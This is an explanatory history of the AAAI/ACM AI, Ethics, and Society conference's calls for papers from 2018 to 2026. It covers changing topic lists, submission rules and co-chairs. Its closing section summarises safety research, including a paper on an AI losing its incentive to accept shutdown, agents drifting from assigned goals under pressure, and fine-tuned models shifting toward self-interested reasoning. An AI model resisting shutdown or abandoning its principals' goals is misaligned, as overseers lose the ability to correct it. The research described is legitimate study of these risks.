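# The calls for papers of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2018 to 2026

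## How the conference began and how its calls work

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is a yearly academic meeting on how artificial intelligence affects people and institutions, and how to build AI systems that behave acceptably. It first met in New Orleans in February 2018. The ninth meeting ran in Malmö, Sweden, from 12 to 14 October 2026, according to AAAI's proceedings page (2026). Two learned societies founded the conference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) represents AI researchers and runs one of the field's main annual conferences. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers computing as a whole and has a special interest group for AI, ACM SIGAI.

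Some months before each meeting, the organisers publish a call for papers, a public notice of the research they want, the rules for submitting it and the deadline. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so a call serves them roughly as a journal's scope and submission rules serve a historian. Authors submit papers, reviewers read them, and the program co-chairs (the researchers who run the selection that year) decide which to accept.

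Every AIES call contains a list of topics of interest, which is different from a list of open problems. In mathematics, an open problem is stated as a conjecture, and mathematicians agree that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. Two of the twelve topics in the first call, AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, are just the phrases "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". A paper on whether human-level AI is possible would fit the first topic, as would a paper on how to tax it, and no result could settle the topic.

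The organisers came closest to posing real problems in the call for the 2021 meeting, AIES's *Call for Papers* (2020), where they asked, among other things, how to formalise fairness and bias so as "to allow properties of intelligent systems to be evaluated and guaranteed". That at least hints at a test, since somebody could check a system against a good formalisation. Most of the other items that year still describe a kind of work, such as "Empirical research into the impacts of AI systems". For 2022, in AIES's *Call for Papers*, the organisers introduced a special theme with a series of questions. One was "How should AI systems talk to humans?", and it is hard to say what would count as an answer. For the general list, they went back to naming only subjects.

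The topic lists are also open. Since 2021, the calls have usually described them as "illustrative, not exhaustive", so authors may submit papers on unlisted subjects. When a topic disappears from the list, the organisers have stopped advertising for papers on it but have not ruled them out.

### From workshops to a conference

Before AIES began, AAAI's annual conference hosted workshops on AI and ethics in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and the last two were called "AI, Ethics and Society". The first was a full-day workshop at AAAI-15. The second met in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. Its notice, the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), lists topics from "Autonomous agents in the military" to "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity". Most of the afternoon was about AI safety, with Stuart Russell speaking on value alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human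 values or intentions) and Paul Christiano on human oversight. The third, AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society*, met in San Francisco on 4 February 2017 and closed with a panel titled "Value Alignment: what and how?" Three of the four panelists, Vincent Conitzer, Matthias Scheutz and Toby Walsh, later served as program co-chairs of AIES.

The University of Oxford held a similar workshop in 2016, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, to get people from different disciplines talking. Walsh was on the program too, as was Francesca Rossi, who would run the AI side of the first AIES.

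It seems safe to infer that AIES succeeded the workshops, although the founders did not present it that way in their announcement. It has the same name as the last two workshops and many of the same topics, and four of the six organisers of the 2017 workshop sat on the first AIES program committee, which AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018) lists in full. SIGAI's officers, Koenig, Das and colleagues (2019), wrote in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report* that the group co-founded AIES in 2017 "to fill a scientific void". They did not say what the void was, but after three years of workshops it was presumably the lack of a full conference with its own proceedings. Koenig, Das and colleagues (2018), in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, had put the group's financial stake in AIES at 50 percent.

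ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced AIES on 20 September 2017 and gave authors just under six weeks, until 31 October, to submit papers. They would hear back on 15 December, and final versions were due on 1 March, after the meeting, so that authors could include what they had learned from the discussions. The notice lists the chair for law as "TBD". AAAI was also advertising a related symposium, "AI and Society", which Rossi and Walsh organised with Brent Venable for March 2018 at Stanford. The AAAI call for it closed four days before the AIES one and listed similar topics.

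The first AIES presented its papers on 2 and 3 February 2018 at the Hilton New Orleans Riverside, where AAAI-18, that year's edition of the larger AAAI conference, also opened on 2 February. The evening before, a public panel at Tulane University discussed "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". In their retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society*, Kuipers and Mattei (2018) explain why the two conferences were held together. The organisers wanted to highlight the overlap between them, and AAAI supplied the logistics. (The abstract gives the date as 13 February, evidently a slip for 1–3 February.) The sponsors included IBM Research, DeepMind's ethics unit and PricewaterhouseCoopers, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, both concerned with extreme risks.

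### The parts of a call

An AIES call opens with a paragraph or more on why the conference exists. In the first call, the organisers named four concerns: value alignment, data handling and bias, regulations, and workforce displacement. They argued that only "a multi-disciplinary and multi-stakeholder effort can find the best ways" to deal with them. The disciplines they listed were ethics, philosophy, economics, sociology, psychology, law, history and politics.

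The organisers gave no reasons for using a word as strong as "only". The claim is easier to believe for some of the four concerns than for others. Measuring bias in a text classifier is a machine learning task, and the first meeting had a paper on it. But deciding which biases the law should forbid is not, and AI researchers have no special training in predicting what happens to wages.

The topic list comes next, followed by the submission rules, which cover length, format, review, prior publication and where the proceedings will appear. The early calls also mention prizes. In 2018 the Partnership on AI, a body set up by technology companies, paid $1,000 for the best paper.

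The first AIES had one program co-chair for each area: Rossi (IBM and the University of Padova) for AI, Gary Marchant (Arizona State University) for law, Huw Price (Cambridge) for philosophy and Jason Furman (Harvard) for jobs. AIES scheduled four sessions of AI papers, but only two on law and two on philosophy. Jobs had an invited talk but no session of its own, and Furman, an economist, chaired the sessions on value alignment and on bias.

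The organisers still labelled chairs by area in 2019 but dropped the labels in 2020. In the calls since 2021, they have instead promised co-chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy. Three people covered those four fields in 2024, and AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026) again lists three co-chairs for 2026: Aylin Caliskan, S. Matthew Liao and Daniel S. Schiff.

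### The non-archival option

Every call has included an exception for researchers who would otherwise have to choose between AIES and the publication that counts in their own field. It does more than any other rule to make a conference of many disciplines workable. Computer scientists treat a paper in conference proceedings as a finished publication, but philosophers and economists mostly want a journal article, and some journals refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings.

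A philosopher who wants to publish a paper on moral responsibility for AI decisions in a journal can also present it at AIES by choosing the non-archival option, even if the journal is already reviewing it. Under AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), she registers a title and abstract by 14 May and submits the full paper, anonymized, by 21 May. She may have posted a preprint, but she must not cite it, because that would reveal her identity. Reviewers judge her paper by the same standard as all the others. If they accept it, she provides a one-page abstract for the proceedings and a link to the full text, which she guarantees will work for at least two years. She or a co-author must register and present the work in person in Malmö. Because the proceedings include only the abstract, the journal can still publish the full paper.

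If the journal accepts the article before she submits it to AIES, she can no longer submit it, because the organisers bar anything that a journal or archival conference has already accepted. In 2018, a philosopher could submit even work that a journal had already published, as long as only the abstract went into the proceedings. The organisers ended this with the 2021 call and gave no reason, though they had written in the two previous calls that, other things being equal, "we prefer work that is more novel". In AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2023, they added an explicit welcome for papers still under review at a journal.

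The option can leave readers without the full paper. The link is guaranteed for only two years, which is short for a scholarly record, and the guarantee for the 2018 papers expired long ago. If an author has let the link die and never published the paper elsewhere, the proceedings preserve only one page.

### How the rules changed

| Meeting | Dates | Length | Review | Already published work | Proceedings |
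|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2–3 February, beside AAAI-18 | 6 pages + 1 of references | single-blind | abstract only | AAAI and ACM |
| 2019 | 27–28 January, beside AAAI-19 | 6 + 1 | double-blind | abstract only | AAAI and ACM |
| 2020 | 7–8 February, beside AAAI-20 | 6 + 1 | double-blind | abstract only | AAAI and ACM |
| 2021 | 19–21 May, online | 6–10 + references | double-blind | barred | AAAI and ACM |
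| 2022 | 1–3 August | 6–10 + references | double-blind | barred | AAAI and ACM |
| 2023 | 8–10 August | 6–10 + references | double-blind | barred | AAAI and ACM |
| 2024 | 21–23 October | up to 10 + references | double-blind | barred | AAAI |
| 2025 | 20–22 October | up to 10 + references | double-blind | barred | AAAI |
| 2026 | 12–14 October | up to 10 + references | double-blind | barred | AAAI |

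Single-blind review hides the reviewers' names from authors, and double-blind review also hides the authors' names from reviewers. The organisers of AIES switched from single-blind to double-blind review in the 2019 *Call for Papers*, where they also asked authors to put their main discipline on the first page. Reviewers would therefore know an author's discipline but not their name. The 2021 organisers explained that the discipline label was to help them pick reviewers.

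In the same 2019 call, the organisers changed the 2018 requirement that papers "adopt a scientific approach" to "a rigorous approach". They didn't explain the change. The likeliest reason is that a philosopher's argument or a reading of case law can be rigorous without being science in the usual sense, and the old wording could have put off people whom the rationale was meant to attract. In AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2020, the organisers went further and listed "critical, empirical, philosophical, aesthetic" work, ethnography and case studies among the approaches they expected. For 2021 and 2022, they replaced the requirement for rigour with one for a "substantive contribution to knowledge in one or more fields".

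Page limits also changed to suit the same authors. Six pages is normal for a computer science conference but cramped for legal or philosophical argument, and a single page of references is even more restrictive for anyone in law. From 2021 authors could write up to ten pages, which the organisers estimated at no more than 8,000 words, with unlimited references as long as they were "non-discursive", meaning that authors could not add argument in the notes. The organisers dropped the six-page minimum in 2024.

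AIES also stopped meeting alongside the AAAI conference, which had hosted it. AAAI first listed the fourth meeting for Vancouver on 8 and 9 February 2021, but it took place online that May. The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the move online, though the organisers did not mention it in the call. It does not explain why AIES has met separately ever since, in August or October.

Publishing moved in the opposite direction, from ACM to AAAI. The announcement of September 2017 named only the ACM library for the proceedings. The first full call named both societies' libraries, as did every call up to 2023. Since AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2024, the proceedings have gone to the AAAI library alone. The organisers gave no reason for this change either. ACM's name is still in the title of the proceedings, but AAAI's page for the series, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024),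 lists only AAAI as sponsor.

The 2024 call introduced two more changes. Authors may now add a page of optional statements on ethical considerations, positionality (how the researchers' own background bears on the work) and adverse impact. They may not use the page to discuss weaknesses of method, which belong in the paper itself. The organisers also banned text generated by large language models such as ChatGPT, unless the text is part of the experiment. Authors may still use a model for "editing or polishing author-written text", but they may not list one as an author or cite one as a source. The organisers did not explain how to tell heavy polishing from generation. The 2026 call lists possible penalties for proven plagiarism, with or without a language model: rejection or retraction, a letter to the author's employer, and exclusion from AAAI meetings.

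The latest changes are meant to handle the volume of submissions. In the 2025 *Call for Papers*, the organisers required authors to register an abstract a week ahead, so that they could estimate the load and adjust the program committee. They also warned that they would reject badly formatted papers without review. The 2019 organisers had tried a separate abstract deadline too, but dropped it, saying "it caused too much confusion".

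## How the topic lists changed from 2018 to 2026

AIES has published nine topic lists, and the organisers kept the previous year's list unchanged only once. A list's length is a poor guide to what it covers, because the organisers in some years put topics on one line that those in other years spread over three.

| Year | Place | Form of the list | Main change | Program co-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
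| 2018 | New Orleans | 12 items | first list | Furman, Marchant, Price, Rossi |
| 2019 | Honolulu | 13 items | surveillance and manipulation added | Conitzer, Hadfield, McAfee, Vallor |
| 2020 | New York | 23 items | societal impact first; fairness gone | Markham, Powles, Walsh, Washington |
| 2021 | online | 7 kinds of research, with examples | sorted by purpose | Fourcade, Kuipers, Lazar, Mulligan |
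| 2022 | Oxford and online | 24 items and a theme | 2020 list restored | Calo, Mara, Scheutz, Zimmermann |
| 2023 | Montreal | 25 items | health, content moderation, race and gender added | Das, Davis, Firth-Butterfield, London |
| 2024 | San Jose | 16 items | items merged; fairness back | Ganapini, Renda, Varshney |
| 2025 | Madrid | the same 16 items | none | Burton, Flórez Rojas, Mattei, Páez |
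| 2026 | Malmö | 30 items under 5 headings, one printed twice | headings for power, labour and critique | Caliskan, Liao, Schäfer, Schiff |

The conference's own pages are inconsistent about the co-chairs in three of these years. Annette Zimmermann is missing from the 2022 call but appears in that year's programme (AIES, 2022). Lorena Flórez Rojas is in the 2025 call but not in the programme guide. The 2026 committee page omits Mirko Schäfer, whom Ericson names as a fourth co-chair in *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*.

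### Society moves to the top, 2018 to 2020

Most of the 12 items in 2018 concerned AI systems themselves: how to build ethical ones, explain their decisions and control them. "Societal impact of AI" came eleventh. For 2019, AIES reworded several items and added one new subject, "AI and surveillance/manipulation of people". The organisers gave no reason, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal probably influenced the addition. News that the political consultancy had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users broke in March 2018, some months before the deadline.

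In 2020 AIES reordered its topics, putting "Cultural, political, and other societal impacts of AI" first, followed by surveillance and then jobs. Value alignment and moral decision making came eleventh. The organisers added geopolitics, vulnerable groups, environmental harm and the infrastructures of AI. They also asked for work on "AI and literature, performance, counter-culture, resistance", an unusual topic for a computer science conference.

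Another new item, "When, why and how to ban, restrict, cost and tax AI", is the bluntest in the nine lists. Most of the others are worded as if somebody will deploy the system.

The opening paragraph changed in the same direction. The organisers now mentioned "AI-hype", added inequality and "power relations" to the concerns, and counted people with "lived experience" of AI's effects as experts. The foreword to the proceedings, which Springer Professional reproduces, repeats that paragraph almost word for word but does not explain the new list.

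### Research sorted by purpose, 2021

In the 2021 call, the organisers replaced the flat list of topics with seven kinds of research, ordered roughly from finding out what AI does to fixing it. Under these headings they described 15 narrower kinds of work, nearly all with examples. They suggested a reason for the change, writing that the "early days of shaking us awake are done" and that researchers should now deepen the diagnosis and chart a way forward.

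Software that ranks job applicants illustrates the scheme. An empirical paper would report which employers use the software and what happens to the people it ranks low. Evaluative research into impacts would assess whether a low ranking wrongs those people, or whether the software complies with existing law. Evaluative research into goals would determine what a fair ranking is. Under the heading on ethical knowledge, a computer scientist could then turn that answer into a formal definition and test the software against it.

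The remaining headings cover remedies. An engineer might build in an audit trail, which is a technical method. A company might involve applicants in the design, which is a sociotechnical method because it concerns both the technology and the people and institutions around it. A lawyer might compare data protection with consumer protection as ways to restrain the employer.

Two papers in AIES's *Accepted papers* for 2021 fit the scheme quite well. Lan Li and colleagues presented an empirical study of recruiters' perspectives on hiring algorithms, and Tom Sühr and colleagues evaluated a technical remedy by asking whether fair ranking improves outcomes for minorities in online hiring.

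The scheme makes authors consider the purpose of their paper, which a list of subjects does not. But it's harder to scan and can leave subjects out. The 2021 call doesn't mention the environmental impact of AI, an item in 2020, even in its examples. Someone who had measured the electricity used to train a model could have submitted the paper under "Empirical research into the impacts of AI systems", but would have had to work that out without help from the call.

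### The old list and a new theme, 2022 and 2023

The next organisers dropped the scheme after one year and went back to the 2020 list. They added one item, on highly advanced AI, and added "interpretable AI" and "AI for social good" to two existing items. The other 21 items are word for word the same. The organisers introduced the list as topics "for the AIES conference series", which suggests that they saw it as belonging to the conference rather than to each year's organisers.

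The organisers' own contribution was the theme, the interaction of humans and AI, which they set out in ten questions. These range from what effects "gendered persona" have on how people perceive AI, which a psychologist could test by experiment, to whether AI should be allowed to nudge and persuade people, a moral question that no experiment would settle alone. Others concern AI as a boss, AI in teams such as the police or the military, and how far AI must be able to explain its decisions. The organisers also asked for papers on how robots and automation might dehumanise warfare, policing and social services.

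By 2023 the theme had shrunk to a single item, "Human-AI interaction / teaming". AIES added health, content moderation and public administration, all areas where people encounter AI systems. "AI, race, and gender" was also a new item, though the 2022 organisers had touched on both within the theme. The item on bans and taxes disappeared. The word "resistance" was also dropped, and its nearest successor was "AI and social movements". "Manipulation" was removed too, so surveillance was now listed without it. The organisers also cut the items on new concepts, speculative designs and research methods, which were broad enough to cover almost any paper.

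### Merging and regrouping, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 list has 16 items, down from 25 in the list before it, mostly because AIES merged topics. It combined regulation and governance with control, safety and security, combined environmental costs with climate, and put literature and the arts into one item on creativity. It reduced geopolitics and employment to single words in a long item on societal impacts.

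The 2024 list dropped content moderation, and race and gender, both of which had been listed for only one year. It also put "Trustworthy AI systems" first and moved societal impacts, which had come first in every flat list since 2020, to fifteenth. *AIES-24 Preface* (Das and Green, 2024) gives no reason for these changes. AIES used the same 16 items in the same order in 2025.

The call for 2026 is the most elaborate since 2021. The organisers from AIES grouped the topics under five headings:

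- Power, Governance, and Political Economy
- AI Systems, Values, and Ethical Design
- AI in Social and Institutional Domains
- Work, Labor, and Global Inequalities
- Critique, Consequences, and Limits of AI

The 2026 list puts power first and gives critique its own heading, but it keeps all 16 of the 2025 items, some slightly reworded. The organisers added 13 items and printed "AI, markets, and competition" twice, under power and under work, perhaps by mistake. The group on the design of AI systems is still the longest, with nine items.

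Several of the additions concern what happens after a system is deployed: redress for people it harms, failures, "non-adoption in practice", and dependency. Others concern people whom earlier lists had mentioned only in general terms, if at all, such as Indigenous communities and people in the Global South. "Resistance" returned, now with "refusal". The organisers listed environmental costs under critique and added a separate item on "Green" design, so a paper could measure the damage or try to reduce it.

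Here the organisers gave their reasons, writing that AI systems are "no longer experimental artifacts" and that their effects increasingly come from "scaling and institutional entrenchment rather than technical choices alone". So they encouraged papers "grounded in real-world AI deployments and institutional settings", along with comparisons between countries and accounts of how people practise ethics inside organisations. This explanation gives authors a better idea of what the organisers want than most of the listed topics do.

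### Fairness, with and without an item

Fairness research is about whether an AI system treats people and groups as it should, for instance whether a lending model wrongly rejects more applicants of one race than another. In the 2018 and 2019 topic lists, fairness shared an item with transparency. One of the eight paper sessions at the first meeting was on "Bias and fairness", according to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), with papers on text classification, decision trees and black-box models.

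The 2020 call dropped the item on fairness. The closest things left were "AI and vulnerable groups" and a mention of bias in the opening paragraph. Authors and reviewers don't seem to have treated the list as an instruction, because 16 of the 71 titles in AIES's *Accepted papers* for 2020 still contain the word "fair" or "fairness".

The 2021 call mentioned fairness only in the details under its headings, in the question about formalising it and in examples on discrimination. About 30 of just over 100 accepted papers named fairness in their titles. This count is crude, since it includes a paper on fair redistricting and misses one on auditing facial recognition, but only a very large error would change the finding that fairness was a common topic. The 2022 call still had no fairness item, though dblp's *AIES 2022* lists two invited talks with fairness in the title, one of them Abeba Birhane's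 "The Limits of Fairness". The item returned in 2024 as "Fairness, equity, and equality in AI", and the organisers added "bias" in 2026.

A topic's absence from the list is very weak evidence that the organisers didn't want papers on it. The lists are open, and a paper on lending could go under vulnerable groups or ethical models anyway. Authors also learn what a conference accepts from its past papers, and in 2022 the organisers told them to look at earlier calls and programs. Organisers may even leave out a subject because they already get plenty of papers on it. Nobody at AIES has given that as the reason, but by 2020 fairness needed little promotion and had its own conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

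None of the nine lists has an item on generative AI or language models. Yet Das and Green record that the best paper of 2024 was *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. Two of the four discussion sessions in AIES's *Program Guide* (2025) also had language models in their titles.

A subject could also be on the list without appearing in any accepted title. The 2020 call added the environment, but none of the 71 titles accepted that year mentions the environment, climate or energy. Perhaps nobody submitted a paper on the subject, or perhaps the reviewers rejected those they received.

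### Work and jobs

Work was never dropped as completely as fairness was, but its coverage has varied more. It had one item in 2018 and 2019, "Impact of AI on workforce", and two in 2020, one on jobs and one on labour and markets. The 2021 organisers mentioned automation and "labor rights and employee activism in the tech sector" as examples. Both 2020 items returned in 2022, but only one remained in 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 the only mention of work was the word "employment". In 2026 work got a heading, with one item on the future of work and another on labour relations, worker surveillance and automation.

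Papers on work continued to appear at the conference regardless of the topic lists. In 2020 Rida Qadri presented one on solidarity among platform workers in Jakarta. The 2025 list had only that single word on the subject, but the meeting included a session called "Integrating AI into the Workplace" and a poster by Mengchen Dong and colleagues reporting that workers managed by AI "tolerate lower pay without demotivation". Mohamed Abdalla presented a guide to resistance for tech workers three years after "resistance" had last appeared in a call.

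### Do the co-chairs explain the changes?

The topic lists may have changed because new people run the selection each year and list the topics that interest them. Thirty-five people have served as program co-chairs, and none has served twice.

The organisers change completely every year, so turnover can't explain why the topic list changed a great deal in some years and not at all in 2025. The mix of disciplines can't explain it either, because the organisers have promised co-chairs from the same four areas every time since 2021, and the list has taken five different forms in those years. Turnover also doesn't easily explain the 2022 list, because that year's organisers passed over their immediate predecessors' scheme and revived a list by four people who had left two years earlier.

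The interests of particular people might explain more. The 2021 call had a whole heading on how AI systems might represent and acquire ethical knowledge, and one of that year's organisers was Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who studies ethics as a "foundational domain of knowledge for robots", according to a biography on the page *Keynote Speakers*. Much of the same call is about normative and evaluative research, and another organiser, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher who directs research on the "normative philosophy of computing", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Seth Lazar*. The 2022 theme fits the work of Matthias Scheutz, who runs a laboratory on human-robot interaction, and Martina Mara, a professor of robopsychology. Fairness came back in 2024 under Kush Varshney, who had co-authored two papers on fairness and discrimination at the 2020 meeting.

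However, these matches are easy to find after the fact. Each team has three or four people with several interests each, so something on the list will nearly always fit somebody. Some topics also don't fit the pattern. The list had one item on work in 2018 and 2019, when one co-chair was responsible specifically for jobs, and two in 2020, when the organisers dropped that post.

The conference co-chairs, who run the meeting as a whole, may account for some of the continuity, though the evidence is mixed. Varshney was one of the program co-chairs who first issued the list, and he became a conference co-chair in 2025, when it stayed the same. But Sanmay Das also went from program co-chair in 2023 to conference co-chair in 2024, when the list changed a lot.

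The conference co-chairs for 2026 were Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson, both of Umeå University. A year earlier, they had presented *AI Policy for Whom?* in the Madrid meeting's opening session, "Shifting Power in AI Ecosystems". In that paper, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) argue that policies such as the EU's AI Act serve corporate interests, and they propose an "explicitly anti-capitalist approach". The 2026 call's heading on power and political economy may derive from the paper, but the evidence is only circumstantial, since nobody has said who drafted the call. The call is also much milder. It doesn't mention capitalism, and its wording allows for AI countering "power asymmetries" as well as entrenching them.

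## Value alignment, control and human-level AI in the calls

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended harm, and some worry most about systems far more capable than today's. The first AIES call included three topics from AI safety: value alignment, control, and human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The organisers have mentioned value alignment in every call and listed control in every year except 2021, but they have listed human-level AI in only three years.

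| Meeting | Value alignment | Control and safety | Human-level AI and extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "Value alignment" | "Controlling AI" | "Human-level AI" |
| 2019 | "Value alignment and AI safety" | "Meaningful human control of AI" | "Human-level AI" |
| 2020 | "Value alignment and moral decision making" | "Meaningful control, safety, and security of AI" | none |
| 2021 | an example under research on goals | none | "existential risks", as an example |
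| 2022 | as in 2020 | as in 2020 | "Highly advanced / human-level AI and implications" |
| 2023 | as in 2020 | as in 2020 | none |
| 2024 and 2025 | as in 2020 | "Governance, regulation, control, safety, and security of AI" | none |
| 2026 | as in 2020, plus "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" | as in 2024, plus the new oversight item and one on agents and robots | none |

### Value alignment

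Value alignment involves an engineering problem and a question about whose values count. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, a paper by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in the conference's first proceedings (dblp, *AIES 2018*, 2018), illustrates both. A kidney exchange arranges swaps among patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Often several sets of swaps would help the same number of people, and the algorithm has to pick one. Freedman and colleagues asked people which facts about a patient should matter and had them choose between pairs of invented patients. They estimated from these choices how much weight each fact carried, then used the weights to break ties.

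Most of that is the engineering problem of getting a system to act on a given group's values. But the invented patients differed in how much they drank, among other things. A better estimate of the weights wouldn't settle whether drinking should count against a patient, or whether survey respondents are the right people to decide.

The 2018 item, "Value alignment", covers all of this. The 2019 item adds "AI safety", which shifts the emphasis towards engineering. For 2020 the organisers merged value alignment with a separate item on moral decision making by machines, and moved safety to the item on control. The merged item shifts the emphasis towards working out what a system ought to do, and every flat list since has kept its wording.

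Value alignment was also the first concern listed in the opening sentence of the 2018 and 2019 calls. The AIES organisers left it out of the longer 2020 version, though they kept "safety and security". They gave no reason, but they were probably making room for social and political concerns, since they moved societal impacts to the top of the list in the same call.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2019 meeting, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who was a program co-chair that year, compare a reward function (the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour) to an employment contract. No contract covers every situation. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, because law and custom fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and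 Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can use the norms around them to fill such gaps. But communities have different norms, so someone still has to choose whose norms the robot learns.

The 2021 call is the only one that puts the two parts of alignment under separate headings. Under research on goals, the AIES organisers suggested asking "how to philosophically conceptualize alignment with human values". Under technical research, they asked whether a system should represent ethical knowledge as rules, utility functions, stories or neural networks. For the kidney exchange, whether drinking should matter is a question for the first heading, and how to encode the answer is a question for the second.

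By 2025 the question of whose values AI should follow was getting a lot of attention. About a dozen titles in the conference's 2025 program guide contain some form of the word "align". Around half of these concern differences between people or how to combine their views, such as *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik. The organisers put that paper in a session called "Alignment with Whom?"

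The conference accepted engineering papers too, including in 2026. A notice from the Technical University of Munich, *The ii group has two papers accepted at the 9th AAAI/ACM Conference*, gives the abstract of *Follow the Norm*, by Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned three openly available models, training them further on a small set of examples from a dataset of social norms about fairness and cheating. The examples either followed the norms or broke them. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas and examined both the chosen actions and the reasons.

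Models trained on the norm-breaking examples shifted from citing safety rules to citing self-interest. Instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, could suppress the shift or bring it out. Auditing only the training data or only the prompt could therefore miss the problem. The models were small (9 to 12 billion parameters), so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in the largest models.

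### Control, safety and oversight

The 2018 item "Controlling AI" could refer to anything from an off switch to an export ban. Ryan Carey's paper at the first meeting, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, was about the off switch. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework he examined, an AI system doesn't know exactly what its user wants and learns it from what the user does. An order to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be bad, so the system has a reason to obey.

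Carey showed that this reason can disappear if the programmers make a mistake, such as leaving the user's real preferences out of the possibilities the system considers. The system may then become confident in a wrong answer and learn nothing new from the order to shut down. He argued for designs in which shutdown depends on one small, verified component working correctly, because programmers are unlikely to get a whole model of human preferences right.

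The 2019 item, "Meaningful human control of AI", uses a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons and is more demanding. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target a system proposes has formal control, but few people would call it meaningful. A researcher who uses the phrase carefully has to specify what the person in charge must know, how much time they need and whether they can really refuse.

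In 2020 the organisers dropped the word "human" from the item on control and added safety, which concerns accidental harm, and security, which concerns attackers. In 2024, when they merged items throughout the list, they combined all three with governance and regulation, so a paper on off switches and a paper on the EU's AI Act fell under the same item. Control moved from sixteenth of 25 items in 2023 to part of the second of 16 in 2024, and value alignment rose from fifteenth to third.

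The merger could also be defended on its merits. Matthijs Maas's paper at the first meeting, *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'*, had treated accidents and regulation as one subject. Maas borrowed the idea of a normal accident from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that when the parts of a system are tightly linked and hard to see into, small faults will eventually combine and spread before anybody can stop them. Maas argued that even narrow AI applications often fit this description, so regulators should plan for such failures.

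In 2026 the AIES organisers kept the merged item and added "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems", the first mention of scalable oversight in an AIES call. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. If a model writes a 50,000-line program, no reviewer can read it all carefully, but the reviewer might use a second model to find the suspicious parts. A researcher then has to show that the second model finds real faults and doesn't share the first one's blind spots. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list scalable oversight among the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda.

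The same call has an item on "Ethics and safety in agents, embodied intelligence, and robots". Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and AIES had papers on them before the organisers added the topic to the call. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues presented *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, in which they gave each agent a goal in its instructions and then pressured it towards a competing goal over a long run. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Those models are now well out of date, but the test can be repeated on newer ones.

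A second paper in the TUM notice, *No One to Blame*, deals with responsibility for agents. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard everyone tries. They compiled 20 diagnostic questions from the literature and 27 expert interviews, and found 17 of the 20 conditions they cover in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The result would be more persuasive if they had also tried the questions on a system with clear lines of responsibility and found fewer of the conditions there.

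In the 2026 call, "control" also refers to people's power over AI systems. In the opening paragraphs, the organisers ask "who controls, deploys and governs" these systems, and they worry about power being held by a few. An engineer could solve the off-switch problem completely without addressing that worry, and could even make it worse, because a perfectly obedient system is most useful to whoever owns it.

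### Human-level AI and existential risk

The organisers removed human-level AI from the list in 2020, although "Speculative future AI design and implications" could still cover some work on it. The 2022 organisers brought it back as "Highly advanced / human-level AI and implications", which is a better item than the original. A system can be far better than people at programming and worse at other things, and with "highly advanced" in the item, authors can write about such a system without arguing over whether it has reached the human level. The word "implications" also gives them some idea of what kind of paper to write.

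The 2023 call omitted both items. Submissions were due on 15 March, one day after OpenAI released GPT-4, so AIES stopped inviting papers on human-level AI just as newspapers were taking up the subject. Nobody explained the decision. The organisers also cut the speculative item, so they may have wanted papers on AI already in use, which the 2026 organisers explicitly requested.

Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, appears only in the 2021 call. It comes last among the examples of "moral diagnosis", after surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. The heading covers "existing and feasible AI systems", so a paper on existential risk would have had to argue that the dangerous system could be built. The organisers also asked for an evaluation of the risk, so a paper proposing a technical way to reduce it would have belonged under another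 heading.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a 2020 AIES paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, questions the division between present and distant harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how capable the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain they are and how extreme. For example, recommendation algorithms might slowly damage democracy. The technology exists today, but the effects are quite uncertain and could last for generations, so research on them doesn't fit clearly under either label. The paper suggests that researchers state where their work falls on each of the four scales.

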